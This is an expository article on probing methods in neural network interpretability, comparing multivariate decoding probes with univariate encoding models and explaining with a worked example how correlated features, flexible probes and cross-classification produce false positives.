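# Multivariate Decoding and Univariate Encoding as Probes of Neural Networks, and Their False Positives

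## The two directions of probing and the errors each can make

Probing is a family of statistical methods for finding out which properties of an input a neural network represents in its internal activity. Each layer of a language model turns an input sentence into a list of numbers, called the activation vector. BERT, a text model that much of this literature studies, has twelve layers with 768 numbers in each. Each number is a *unit*. A researcher may want to know whether the units represent the tense of the verb or, in a speech model, the identity of the speaker. These properties are called *features*, and the researcher defines them without reference to the network.

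Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing Artificial Neural Networks*, define a probe as a supervised model that finds the best mapping between activations and features. "Supervised" means that the researcher knows the feature's value for every input and fits the model to those values. A *decoding probe* predicts the feature from the activations, and an *encoding model* predicts the activations from the features. As researchers usually run them, the two procedures make different errors, though for some purposes the choice between them is a technicality. Much of the argument over which to trust depends on what "false positive" means.

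### Fitting the maps and scoring them

For n inputs and d units, the activations form a table X with n rows and d columns, and the features form a table Y with n rows and at least one column per feature. A two-valued feature, such as past or present tense, can enter Y as +1 or −1. In this notation, *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) describes decoding as f: X → Y and encoding as g: Y → X.

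Most of the work on both sides uses linear maps. A linear decoder for one feature y predicts a weighted sum of the activations, and a linear encoding model for unit j predicts a weighted sum of the features:

- decoding: ŷ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + c
- encoding: x̂ⱼ = b₁y₁ + b₂y₂ + … + b_k y_k + c

Ordinary least squares picks the weights that make the sum of squared prediction errors as small as possible. This breaks down for a decoder with more units than inputs. With 768 units and 400 sentences, infinitely many sets of weights reproduce the 400 labels exactly, and they would do so even if someone had assigned the labels by coin toss. *Ridge regression* deals with this by adding a penalty, λ times the sum of the squared weights, to the quantity that the fit minimises. If every column has mean zero, the constant c drops out and the solutions are:

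- decoding: w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy
- encoding: bⱼ = (YᵀY + λI)⁻¹Yᵀxⱼ

Here I is the identity matrix and xⱼ is the column of X that belongs to unit j. The effect of the penalty is easier to see with a single predictor x, where the formula reduces to w = cov(x, y) / (var(x) + λ/n). *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) derives this form for each principal component of the activations. These components are mutually uncorrelated directions in which the activations vary. Adding λ/n to the denominator shrinks all the weights towards zero, especially those on directions with little variance. Without the penalty, dividing a chance covariance by a tiny variance could produce a large weight.

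*World Properties without World Models* (2026), on how to interpret decoding results from language models, gives a typical method for choosing λ, which is to try twenty values between 0.01 and 1,000 and keep the one that predicts best under leave-one-out cross-validation. In this procedure, each training input in turn is left out of the fit and used as a test. The search uses only the training set. The final score has to come from *held-out data*, which are inputs used neither to fit the decoder nor to choose λ. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, point out that a decoder can reach high accuracy on its own training data even when the activations contain nothing about the feature.

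A decoder of a two-valued feature is usually scored by accuracy, the share of held-out inputs it classifies correctly. Guessing gives 50% when both values are equally common. (A ridge decoder outputs a continuous number, so the researcher thresholds it at zero.) An encoding model is scored by R², which is 1 minus the sum of squared errors divided by the total sum of squares of the activations around their mean. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the model does no better than predicting the mean every time. On held-out data, R² can be negative.

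A decoding score measures how recoverable a feature is from the activations, while an encoding score measures how much of the variation in the activations the feature accounts for. A feature can be very recoverable while accounting for almost none of that variation. In the speech model wav2vec2, Shen and colleagues decoded speaker identity with 94.5% balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the classes) and phone labels (the individual speech sounds) with 70.3%, each at its best layer. These percentages do not show that the speaker matters more to the network than the sounds, because they do not measure how much of the variation either feature accounts for.

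### How many units, and how many features

Discussions of decoding and encoding tend to combine a method's direction with whether it is "univariate" or "multivariate". "Multivariate" can refer to units or to features, which are separate choices. *Neural correlates of kinematic features of passive finger movement*, a brain-imaging study, describes both approaches as multivariate in principle, since encoding estimates a weight for every regressor and decoding a weight for every voxel (a small cube of brain tissue measured by the scanner). *Metric-Learning Encoding Models Identify Processing Profiles of Linguistic Features in BERT's Representations* (Jalouzot, Sobczyk and colleagues, 2024) calls a method unit-multivariate if all units enter the same model, and feature-multivariate if all features do. From here on, "univariate" and "multivariate" refer only to units.

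| | One feature | Several features |
|---|---|---|
| **One unit** | Correlation of a unit with a feature | Ordinary encoding model |
| **Many units** | Ordinary decoding probe | Metric-learning encoding models; the Encoding Probe |

The ordinary probe, at the bottom left, predicts one feature from all 768 units and is given no information about any other feature. The ordinary encoding model, at the top right, predicts one unit from several features. The bottom right corner contains two methods. Metric-learning encoding models use the features on which two inputs differ to predict how far apart the inputs lie in activation space. The Encoding Probe of Shen and colleagues scores a regression from all features to a whole layer.

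An encoding analysis moves down a row, to units taken "many together", only when the researcher pools the units, for instance by summing the prediction error over the layer before running any test. Fitting a ridge regression to all 768 units in one command does not pool them. The encoding formula above gives unit j weights that depend only on the column xⱼ, so with a fixed λ the joint fit is identical to 768 separate fits.

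Direction alone matters little. With one unit and one feature, regressing the unit on the feature gives the same R² (the squared correlation) and the same significance test as regressing the feature on the unit. Kriegeskorte and Douglas argue more generally that a model in either direction is enough if the aim is only to show that brain activity contains information about a stimulus. They consider decoding a good test for information because it handles noise shared across response channels and because researchers test decoders on independent data. Neither advantage comes from the direction of prediction.

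Univariate analysis is usually paired with encoding, and multivariate analysis with decoding, mostly for historical reasons. The standard analysis in functional MRI, as *How machine learning is shaping cognitive neuroimaging* describes it, models each voxel's response as a linear combination of the experimental conditions and runs a test at that voxel. This suited a field that mainly asked where in the brain something happens. In the early 2000s, researchers began to train classifiers on patterns of activity across many voxels. Ivanova and colleagues trace the idea of probing to that period, citing Cox and Savoy in 2003 and Kamitani and Tong in 2005. Several groups began using such classifiers on artificial networks in 2016, and the great majority of network probes since then have been decoders.

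Neuroscientists, meanwhile, were using both methods on the same kind of data and writing about how they differ. Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues (2015), in *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging*, worked out which causal claims each kind of model can support. Ivanova and colleagues (2021) brought the comparison to machine learning and argued that the choice of direction should depend on the research goal. They recommended a decoder for testing whether a feature is predictable at all, and an encoder for testing which of two sets of features is closer to what the network represents. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) include both kinds of model among the neuroscience tools they recommend to people who study networks. Jalouzot and colleagues (2024) wrote that their method is more robust to type-I errors than multivariate decoding and that, unlike univariate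 encoding, it can predict distributed representations as well as local ones.

### A running example, and what "noise" means in it

Let feature A be +1 or −1 with equal frequency. It could be the tense of the verb. Feature B agrees with A on 90% of inputs, which makes their correlation 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. B could be the presence of a word like "yesterday". Each of 768 units follows the same rule:

xⱼ = 0.05 · sⱼ · A + eⱼ

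Each unit has a fixed sign sⱼ, which is +1 for some units and −1 for others. The term eⱼ is noise with mean 0 and variance 1, independent between units. B is not in the rule, so it has no effect on any unit. The researcher has 400 inputs.

A contributes a variance of 0.05² = 0.0025 to one unit, against a noise variance of 1. Even an encoding model with exactly the right weights would therefore reach an R² of only about 0.0025. Here, *distributed representation* means that many units carry the feature and each varies only slightly with it.

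The term "noise" comes from neuroscience. *Encoding and Decoding Models in Cognitive Electrophysiology* (Holdgraf, Rieger and colleagues, 2017) uses it for the non-deterministic part of a response. If a person hears the same recording twice, for example, the electrodes register two different signals. BERT's activations have no such part when dropout (the random switching-off of units used in some training procedures) is disabled, because the same sentence then produces the same activations every time. Here eⱼ therefore stands for everything in the input other than A that affects unit j, such as the other words, the sentence's length, its topic and its punctuation.

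The choice of inputs can also produce covariance by chance. The 400 sentences are a sample of the many possible ones, and the past-tense sentences in that sample may happen to be a little longer than the rest. Any unit that responds to length will then covary with tense. Emneby and colleagues give the typical size of this chance covariance as around σᵥσ_f/√n, for a direction with standard deviation σᵥ and an unrelated target with standard deviation σ_f. In the example, that is 1 × 1/√400 = 0.05. The true covariance between A and any one unit is also 0.05 in magnitude, so A's real effect in a single unit is no larger than what an irrelevant feature would typically show by chance.

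Holdgraf and colleagues describe how brain researchers use repeated trials to estimate an upper bound on the variance that any model could explain. In a deterministic network, where noise is just "the rest of the input", that bound is 100%, so measurement error cannot explain a low R². Either the list of features is incomplete or the model has the wrong form. The noise terms of different units will usually be correlated, because the properties of real sentences that the features leave out affect many units at once. The example assumes that the noise terms are independent to keep the arithmetic simple, which is not realistic.

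### Which null hypothesis?

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis and asks whether the data are too surprising for it. Rejecting a null that is true is a *type-I error*, or false positive. Failing to reject a null that is false is a *type-II error*, or miss. *Testing for context-dependent changes in neural encoding in naturalistic experiments* (2022) defines the type-I error at level α as the probability of getting a p-value of α or less when the null is true. (The p-value is the probability, under the null, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed.) The null in that paper is that there is no difference between two encodings, which is not the null that most people who probe networks have in mind. An error rate only has a meaning relative to a particular null, and at least three are in play when someone asks whether a network "represents" a feature:

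- The *no-information null*: the activations and the feature are statistically independent, P(X | Y) = P(X).
- The *no-contribution null*: the feature explains nothing in the activations once the other features are known. For B in the example, P(X | A, B) = P(X | A).
- The *no-use null*: changing the feature's representation inside the network would not change the network's output.

(Weichwald and colleagues also write their nulls as independence and conditional independence, but their conditional null holds the other *units* fixed rather than the other features, so it answers a different question.)

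For feature A, the no-information and no-contribution nulls are both false. For feature B, the no-information null is false because B is correlated with A, and A affects the units' activations, so the activations contain information about B. But the no-contribution null is true for B, because B explains nothing more about the activations once A is accounted for. The no-use null doesn't apply to either feature yet, because the example has no output.

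Suppose a researcher trains a decoder to predict B on 320 of the inputs and tests it on the 80 held back. Someone guessing would get 48 or more of the 80 right less than 5% of the time, so if the decoder gets at least 48 right, the researcher can correctly reject the no-information null at the 5% level. But it would be a mistake to then conclude that the network encodes B, because that means rejecting the no-contribution null, which is true and which this test does not address.

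Shen and colleagues describe the same error with a linguistic example, in which a probe predicts the grammatical category of the current word with 85% accuracy. But many words belong almost exclusively to one category, so the probe may be relying on information about which word it is and predicting the category from that. Collecting more data makes a researcher who confuses the two nulls more likely to make this error, because a larger sample increases the chance of rejecting the no-information null.

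This also limits Kriegeskorte and Douglas's argument that decoding errs on the safe side. They argue that a decoder whose assumptions do not fit the data will predict worse on held-out inputs, which makes a false claim of information less likely. That is right for the null hypothesis of no information, but it does not protect against wrongly concluding that the network encodes B over and above A.

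Jalouzot and colleagues' claim that decoding is prone to type-I errors makes sense only for the no-contribution null. Their evidence is that a linear classifier could decode each of the top features perfectly from every layer of BERT. Perfect decoding at every layer doesn't show where the network processes tense, but it is less clear whether it is a false positive. As they note, the whole sentence may be recoverable from the activations, in which case the decoding result correctly indicates that the information is there.

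The no-contribution null differs from the no-information null in more than strictness. Suppose a unit equals the product of two independent ±1 features. The unit is statistically independent of each feature separately, so the no-information null is true for both, and a decoder for either feature would correctly find nothing in the unit. Yet both features contribute to the unit, because either one, given the other, determines it completely.

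Fitting a decoding or encoding model cannot test the no-use null, because the test requires changing something inside the network. Emneby and colleagues make such a change in the language model Llama-2-7B to study the birth years of named people. They take the activation for someone born in, say, the 1920s, replace its component along one direction with the value from someone born in the 1980s, and check whether the predicted decade changes. Shen and colleagues say that their method, the Encoding Probe, is observational, so it cannot test this null.

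### The errors of encoding models

An encoding model that includes both A and B as predictors does test the no-contribution null, because B's weight reflects what B adds once A is accounted for. This is its advantage over the ordinary probe. But if the model is fitted to one unit at a time, it may miss A itself, because A's effect in each unit is no larger than sampling noise and most of the 768 tests will come out negative. Missing a distributed feature in this way is a type-II error, or false negative, and the usual precaution against false positives makes it more likely. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each unit would have to pass at 0.05/768, or about 0.000065.

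*Decoding the infant mind* reports a small example of this from brain imaging with ten measurement channels. Infants saw and heard two kinds of audiovisual display. Three channels differed between the displays at the uncorrected 5% level, but none was significant once the threshold was divided by ten to correct for the number of channels. A decoder that used the channels jointly distinguished the displays with more than 75% accuracy. Kriegeskorte and Douglas explain that separate models of each channel have so little power because the models don't combine evidence across channels and treat the responses as independent when the noise in neighbouring channels is correlated.

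Encoding models can make type-I errors as well as misses. One source is the number of tests. If a feature is unrelated to all 768 units and a researcher tests each unit at the 5% level without correction, about 38 units will appear to encode it. The other source is confounding, which also affects the decoder. If the researcher doesn't think of A and fits each unit on B alone, B's covariance with the unit has magnitude 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04, all of it due to A. Including several features guards only against confounds among those features.

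## Why decoding credits a network with correlated features

A decoding probe detects distributed features by adding up evidence from many units. This also lets it predict feature B of the running example, even though B has no effect on any unit.

### Adding up weak signals

In the example, a unit's mean activations for the two tenses differ by only 0.1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. Someone who guessed the tense from the sign of one unit would be right 52.0% of the time.

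Suppose the researcher knows the signs sⱼ. Multiplying each unit by its sign makes all 768 lean the same way, and the researcher can then add them up:

z = (s₁x₁ + s₂x₂ + … + s₇₆₈x₇₆₈) / √768

A's contributions all have the same sign, so before the division they sum to 0.05 × 768 = 38.4 in magnitude. The noise terms are independent and partly cancel, so their sum has a standard deviation of only √768, or 27.7. After the division, z has a noise standard deviation of 1 and a mean of +1.386 or −1.386, depending on A. The two means are 0.1 × √768 = 2.77 apart. A reader that thresholds z at zero errs only when the noise pushes z past zero from its mean, a distance of 1.386, so it gets the tense right 91.7% of the time. No other linear reader does better on these units.

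| Units pooled | Separation (in noise standard deviations) | Accuracy for A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 52.0% |
| 10 | 0.32 | 56.3% |
| 100 | 1.00 | 69.1% |
| 768 | 2.77 | 91.7% |

A real probe has to estimate its weights. A simple method is to weight each unit by its covariance with A in the training data, and ridge regression approaches the same direction as its penalty grows. Each covariance has a true size of 0.05, and with 320 training inputs its typical chance error is 0.056, so the weights are about half noise. The expected accuracy is then about 82%. Correlated noise can reduce accuracy further. If the sign-aligned noise terms of every pair of units had a correlation of just 0.01, they would no longer cancel properly, and even the ideal reader's accuracy would drop to 68%.

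### The same reader predicts B

The researcher trains a decoder on B instead. Each unit's covariance with B is 0.04sⱼ, which is 0.8 times its covariance with A. Least squares computes the weights from these covariances, so each weight in the ideal decoder for B is 0.8 times the corresponding weight in the decoder for A. Multiplying every weight by 0.8 doesn't change the sign of any prediction, so the two decoders give the same answer on every input, and both decode tense.

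Its score for B follows from how often the two features agree. On the 90% of inputs where B has the same value as A, the decoder is right about B whenever it is right about A, which is 91.7% of the time. On the other 10%, it is right about B only when it misreads A, which is 8.3% of the time:

0.9 × 0.917 + 0.1 × 0.083 = 0.834

So B is decodable with 83.4% accuracy from units that B does not affect. If the weights are estimated from 320 inputs, the expected accuracy is about 73%, or 58 to 59 of the 80 held-out inputs, and 48 would be enough to reject the null hypothesis of no information. Recording more units doesn't help, because it only makes the decoding of A more accurate, which raises the score for B towards 90%, the rate at which the two features agree. The grammatical-category example from Shen and colleagues has the same structure, with word identity in place of A.

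### Balanced stimuli and discordant cases

The simplest protection is to choose inputs on which the two features are uncorrelated. If B is the presence of a word like "yesterday", the researcher needs as many present-tense sentences with the word, such as "Yesterday's newspaper lies on the table", as past-tense sentences with it, and equal numbers of present-tense and past-tense sentences without it. On this set, the tense reader still scores 91.7% for A, but it scores 0.5 × 0.917 + 0.5 × 0.083 = 50% for B. A decoder trained on this set would not find B either, because the covariance between B and every unit is zero.

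The other check leaves the training data unchanged and scores the decoder separately on the *discordant cases*, the inputs where A and B disagree. The decoder gets B right on only 8.3% of them. This is more informative than a score of 50% because it shows that the decoder systematically follows A.

For comparison, suppose the network did encode B separately, with an effect of 0.05 per unit in a sign pattern unrelated to A's. A least-squares decoder trained on the original, correlated inputs would then score 94.5% for B overall and 74.5% on the discordant cases. The discordant scores of the two networks (8.3% and 74.5%) fall on opposite sides of 50%, whereas the overall scores (83.4% and 94.5%) could easily be mistaken for those of a weaker and a stronger representation of B. Even when a network represents the feature, one shouldn't expect the discordant score to be as high as the overall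 one. Tense was a good clue to B in the training data, so the decoder gives it some weight and makes more errors when the clue is misleading.

A third option is to hold A fixed by looking only at past-tense sentences, but the usual accuracy measure is then misleading. The decoder predicts that B is present in 91.7% of past-tense sentences, at the same rate for those with B and those without it. Because 90% of these sentences do contain B, the decoder's accuracy is still 83.4%. Its balanced accuracy, the average of 91.7% on sentences with B and 8.3% on those without, is only 50%, which is chance.

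*Why2Speak* (2026), a paper on when a model should speak up in a conversation and when it should stay silent, had both problems. Silence was by far the more common label, so a probe could reach high accuracy by always predicting it. The paper therefore mainly reports AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher probe output than a randomly chosen negative one. The intervention examples came from reconstructed scenarios, while many of the silent ones came from ordinary dialogue, so a probe could have learned to tell the two kinds of conversation apart. When the analysis compared examples only within one family of scenarios, the decision was barely more decodable before the model's reasoning than from the text alone, so the finding that it was decodable that early did not hold up. After the reasoning, the decision remained decodable at close to ceiling.

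All of these checks require the researcher to have thought of A and labelled it. Discordant scoring also needs a lot of data if the test set is random, because 80 inputs would contain only about eight discordant ones, so it is better to write or collect such cases on purpose. Sometimes none exist. For example, if a word belongs to only one grammatical category, no sentence can separate the word from the category.

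### False-positive concept vectors

In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) tried to measure how much probes rely on correlated features in practice by training probes on images without the feature they were supposed to detect. They used ResNet50, an image classifier, and 148 kinds of object, such as cars, dogs and buildings. For each object they trained a linear probe on 50 images with the object and 50 without. The probe's weights, scaled to length 1, form a *concept activation vector*, which researchers often treat as the direction that represents the object in activation space.

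They trained the second, deliberately misaligned probe on the first one's mistakes. For "horse", they ran the first probe on further images without horses until it had wrongly labelled 50 of them as horses. They then trained a new probe to distinguish these 50 false positives from ordinary images without horses, so its training set contained no images of horses.

The ordinary probes averaged 81% accuracy and the misaligned probes 74% on the same test images, half of which contained the object. The two vectors for an object had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, where 1 means they point in the same direction and 0 means they are perpendicular. For comparison, the vectors for "sink" and "toilet", objects that tend to appear in the same rooms, had a similarity of 0.44. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that a significant portion of the ordinary probes' accuracy comes from spurious correlations,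 such as pasture in pictures of horses.

These two numbers don't establish that by themselves, because the second probe was trained on images selected using the first. In the running example, the ideal tense reader misclassifies 8.3% of present-tense sentences as past-tense because their noise lines up with the signs sⱼ. Suppose the researcher trains a second decoder to distinguish these sentences from ordinary present-tense ones. The two groups differ on average only along the pattern sⱼ, so with enough data the second decoder learns the same direction as the first, with a cosine similarity of 1. If its threshold lies midway between the group means, it classifies tense with about 89% accuracy, even though its training data included no past-tense sentences. Yet there is no confound, since tense is the only feature in the units that the first reader could have used.

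The same paper provides better evidence through a version of the balanced-stimuli check. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues cut the objects out of the test images and put them on random backgrounds that did not contain the object, so that the scenery was no longer a clue. The ordinary probes fell from 82.9% on unaltered images to 55.1%, barely above chance. Some of the drop may come from the network handling such unusual images badly. Even the best of the ten probing methods they tried, which used outlines of the objects during training, reached only 60.7% on the altered images. But an otherwise similar method, without the best method's constraint of equal weights across positions, fell only from 63.3% to 59.0%. The much larger drop for the ordinary probes suggests that much of their advantage on the original images came from the backgrounds. Visualisations support this, since the vector for "car"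 responded to stretches of road and vegetation.

How a probe computes its weights also affects how much it relies on a confound. Instead of training a classifier, some researchers use the difference between the average activations with and without the feature as the weights. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues note that a few counterexamples hardly change these averages, while a classifier can adjust to them. In the variant of the running example where the network encodes both features, a mean-difference decoder classifies 59% of the discordant cases correctly, compared with 74.5% for least squares.

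### Conditional probing

A researcher who can't balance the stimuli can give the confound to the probe. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, start from the common practice of comparing a probe on the activations with a probe on some baseline, such as word vectors that ignore the surrounding sentence. If C is the baseline, or control variable, and Perf is a probe's performance at predicting the feature Y, the two procedures are:

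- baselined probing: Perf(X) − Perf(C)
- conditional probing: Perf([C; X]) − Perf([C; 0])

The square brackets mean that the probe receives both inputs side by side. The 0 is a placeholder that carries no information. Conditional probing therefore compares how well the probe predicts Y from the control alone with how well it predicts Y from the control plus the activations.

Baselined probing, which subtracts the control's score from the layer's, can miss information in the layer when the activations and the control carry different parts of the answer. Hewitt and colleagues imagine a layer that encodes grammatical category only for ambiguous words, such as "run", which can be a noun or a verb. Most words are unambiguous, so a probe on the layer scores lower than a probe on the words, and baselined probing gives a negative result. Conditional probing gives a positive result because it measures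 what the layer adds to the information in the word.

In the running example, let tense (A) be the control and B the target. Tense alone predicts B with 90% accuracy, and adding 768 units that carry only a noisy copy of tense leaves accuracy at 90%. The difference is zero, so the probe no longer credits the network with B. If the network did encode B separately, in the way described above, adding the activations would raise accuracy from 90% to 95.9%. Conditional probing therefore tests the no-contribution null, which the previous section associated with encoding models. Because conditional independence is symmetric, B adds nothing to a prediction of the activations once A is known exactly when the activations add nothing to a prediction of B once A is known. An ordinary probe has trouble with correlated features because it omits them, but it can include them as controls and still predict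 B from the activations.

Hewitt and colleagues measure performance in bits of what they call *V-information*. Ordinary mutual information would be of little use here. If a table assigned a unique number to every sentence, the numbers would have as much mutual information with any property of the sentences as BERT's activations do, though nobody could read the property off them. V-information counts only what a chosen family V of probes can extract. The remaining uncertainty about Y, given some input R, is the lowest average loss that any probe in the family achieves:

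H_V(Y | R) = min over f in V of the average of −log f(R)[Y]

Here f(R)[Y] is the probability that the probe f assigns to the correct value of Y. Conditional probing estimates the drop from H_V(Y | C) to H_V(Y | C, X).

When Hewitt and colleagues applied conditional probing to two language models, it mainly recovered information that simple subtraction had hidden. ELMo has a layer of word vectors followed by two layers that take in the context. For coarse grammatical category, baselined probing gave 0.20 bits in the first contextual layer and 0.16 in the second, in line with earlier findings that the first is more syntactic. Conditioning on the word vectors gave 0.22 and 0.20, halving the gap. In RoBERTa, a relative of BERT with twelve contextual layers, baselined probing suggested that information about grammatical category fades in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that only the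 part already available from the word fades, while the part that comes from the context persists much deeper. For named entities and sentiment, conditioning changed nothing in RoBERTa.

Conditional probing corrects only for the control the researcher supplies, and only as far as that control is accurate. Suppose the tense labels are wrong on a random 10% of sentences. The label then predicts B with 82% accuracy, and adding the activations raises the best possible accuracy to about 87%, because the units indicate the true tense where the label is wrong. A researcher would wrongly conclude that the network contributes something about B beyond tense. This is a serious risk when the labels come from an automatic tagger.

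The result of conditional probing also depends on the probe family. If a unit equals the product A × B, as in the earlier example, it determines B once A is known. But a linear probe can't multiply its inputs, so it predicts B no better from A and the unit together than from A alone, and conditional probing with linear probes gives zero. A zero therefore shows only that this family of probes could extract no further information about B from the unit, which may still contain some.

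*Excess Separability* (2026) uses a similar comparison to test whether benchmark questions leaked into a model's training data. The probe has to distinguish two sets of questions that may also differ in wording or topic, so the paper requires comparing it with the strongest classifier that can be built from those surface differences. It also requires a control with randomised labels to account for what the probe can learn by itself.

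### Success in a new context

Another common check is to train the decoder in one context and test it in another. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), for example, trains probes to detect errors in a language model's context. Because digits, units of measurement and length partly reveal the errors, it also tests the probes on a type of error absent from their training data. A probe that fails such a test was probably relying on something specific to its training context, but a pass is harder to interpret. In neuroimaging, where the procedure is called *cross-classification*, researchers have often taken success to mean that the brain's code for the feature is *invariant*, or unaffected by the change of context.

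Soto and Narasiwodeyar (2023), in *Improving the validity of neuroimaging decoding tests*, tested this inference in a case where the answer was already known. In the primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area to process visual input, the code for an object's position depends on its orientation, and the code for orientation depends on position. Five people viewed striped patterns at four positions and four orientations during fMRI. The researchers trained a linear classifier to distinguish two positions using patterns of one orientation, then tested it on the other orientations. It succeeded in every test for every participant (p < 0.001 each time). By the usual reasoning, V1 would encode position independently of orientation.

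Part of the explanation is that each voxel sums the activity of many neurons. Neurons that prefer different orientations lie close together, so a voxel contains some of each, while preferred position changes gradually across the cortex, on roughly the scale of a voxel. When the stripes rotate, a different set of neurons responds, but the voxel totals, which are the classifier's only input, hardly change. In the reverse test, which decoded orientation across positions, eight analyses worked in the training position and two of these also worked elsewhere. That is more than the 5% expected by chance, but with so few analyses the excess was not quite significant (p = 0.051).

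Soto and Narasiwodeyar showed that the error can arise without any invariance by simulating a code that was completely different in two contexts. They chose how the simulated neurons added up to voxels so that the voxel patterns would be similar. At every noise level where decoding worked, cross-classification gave false positives more often than the nominal 5% rate. Since they tuned the voxels to produce the error, the simulation shows that it is possible but not how common it is. They also acknowledge that a minority of real V1 neurons are insensitive to orientation, so a critic could call the V1 code partly tolerant of changes in orientation.

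A researcher who studies a neural network can read every unit directly, so the voxel problem arises only if the analysis averages units or positions first. But direct access doesn't remove a simpler problem. Cross-classification tests the null hypothesis that nothing carries over between contexts, so rejecting it doesn't show how much does. Suppose tense affects all 768 units in short sentences but only 192 of them in long ones. A decoder with ideal weights for short sentences would score 91.7% on those and 63.5% on long ones. With 80 long test sentences, that is an expected 51 correct answers, which is enough to pass the test even though three quarters of the units don't carry tense in long sentences.

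Soto and Narasiwodeyar recommend adding a test of the opposite null hypothesis, that the code is the same in every context. A researcher should conclude that the code is mostly invariant only if cross-classification succeeds and this second test finds no change. If both are significant, the result is inconclusive. The conclusion depended heavily on the choice of second test. A test for differences in accuracy found none for position in any participant, so combining it with cross-classification would have led to the same wrong conclusion as before. A test that compares the whole distribution of the classifier's continuous output in each context was more sensitive, and found changes in 17 of 20 analyses. For orientation, though, where accuracy was far from its ceiling, the accuracy test was more sensitive. A non-significant result from either test is weak evidence of invariance if the test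 has low power.

### From "decodable" to "represented"

In *Decoding the Brain*, philosophers of neuroscience Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) use cases like these to argue that the "decoder's dictum" is false. This is their name for the principle that being able to decode information from a pattern of neural activity is strong evidence that the pattern represents that information. They define a representation as a state that carries information and plays a role in the system *because* of the information it carries.

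They first reconstruct the reasoning behind the dictum. Successful decoding shows that information is present in the activity. If the brain uses a code, some other part of the brain must be able to decode it. Neurons plausibly do this by taking something like a weighted sum of their inputs, as a linear classifier does. The classifier can therefore stand in for the brain's own decoder, and the brain can presumably read out whatever the classifier can.

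Ritchie and colleagues dispute the last step because a linear classifier is "informationally greedy", meaning that it uses any helpful difference between the conditions, whether or not the brain uses it. Their main example is again V1, where researchers can decode the orientation of a pattern from fMRI but disagree about why this works, since the columns of neurons that share a preferred orientation are too small for the scanner to resolve. One explanation is that each voxel happens to contain slightly more neurons of one preference, and another is that the edges of the stimulus reveal its orientation. Ranking areas by decoding accuracy can even give the wrong answer about which is more specialised for motion. One study decoded motion with 86% accuracy from V1 and only 65% from V5/MT+, although most cells in V5/MT+ respond to the direction of motion and fewer than half of those in V1 do.

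Ritchie and colleagues also do not accept failed decoding as evidence that a representation is absent. Single-neuron recordings in macaques show that certain areas strongly represent face identity, but fMRI decoding could not recover identity from those areas.

Some of this applies only to brain imaging, where the classifier works from a blurred measurement that no neuron receives. But linear classifiers also use any information that predicts the label, and that problem extends to artificial networks. The B decoder had exact access to every unit and the best possible weights, and it still decoded a feature that the network does not separately encode. The inference that Ritchie and colleagues criticise is also common in work on networks. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* describes linear decodability as the standard way to turn the claim that a model has encoded a feature into one precise enough to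 test.

One reasonable defence of decoding is that it establishes what information is *available*. Ritchie and colleagues quote a version from the neuroimaging literature, in which linearly decodable information is available in the sense that a single unit receiving the pattern as input could read it out in one step. They reply that decoding cannot show that the brain can even use the information. The defence is stronger for a neural network, because the next layer usually begins by taking weighted sums of the same numbers that the probe reads. In the running example, a unit in the next layer with weights proportional to sⱼ would carry a signal that predicts B with 83.4% accuracy, which would help if the network's task required a guess about B. So B is available from this layer, and a decoder is a good way to find that out.

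B is available only as far as tense predicts it, so the advantage would disappear on inputs where the two features are unrelated. B's availability also doesn't show that the network uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, classes high probe accuracy as correlational evidence for this reason. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) makes the same distinction, then intervenes on the features that a probe reads.

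## False positives from flexible probes and faulty tests

Decoding can produce false positives even when no correlated feature is involved. The probe may have learned the task by itself, in which case its accuracy is weak evidence about the network. The researcher may also have used a significance test whose assumptions don't hold for the data.

### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe can predict grammatical category from word identity alone if it memorises from its training sentences that "dog" is a noun and "eat" a verb. Testing on held-out sentences doesn't expose this, because most of their words also occur in the training sentences. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that an expressive enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from a representation that loses no information about the input.

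They proposed *control tasks* to measure how easily a probe does this. For grammatical category, they gave each distinct word a random tag from the 45 real ones, drawn in proportion to how often each occurs. A word keeps its random tag wherever it appears, so "dog" might be tagged as an adverb in every sentence. Since these tags follow no linguistic pattern, a probe can predict them only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

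Hewitt and Liang trained probes on the first contextual layer of ELMo:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of size 1,000 | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, restricted to 10 dimensions | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of size 10 | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer gained 0.1 points on the real tags and 21.6 on the random ones, so its extra capacity went almost entirely into memorising words. Shrinking it to ten dimensions barely reduced accuracy on the real task. Dropout, then the most popular way of restraining a probe, didn't help (selectivity was 4.1 with it). The flexible probe also tended to tag singular names ending in "s", such as "Systems" in a company's name, as plural. Hewitt and Liang suspect that it had combined separate clues that a word is plural and that it is a name.

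A linear probe is not always the better choice. On a harder task, predicting which word each word grammatically depends on, probes with hidden layers remained the most accurate even after Hewitt and Liang tuned them for selectivity. Some information about sentence structure may therefore be in a form that a linear probe can't extract.

Selectivity does not protect against correlated features, so the claim in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that high selectivity indicates that the representation genuinely encodes the property is too strong. In the running example, every sentence occurs once, so learning random labels for the training sentences does not help on the held-out ones, and control accuracy is 50%. The ideal decoder for B therefore has a selectivity of 83.4 − 50 = 33.4 points, even though B has no effect on any unit.

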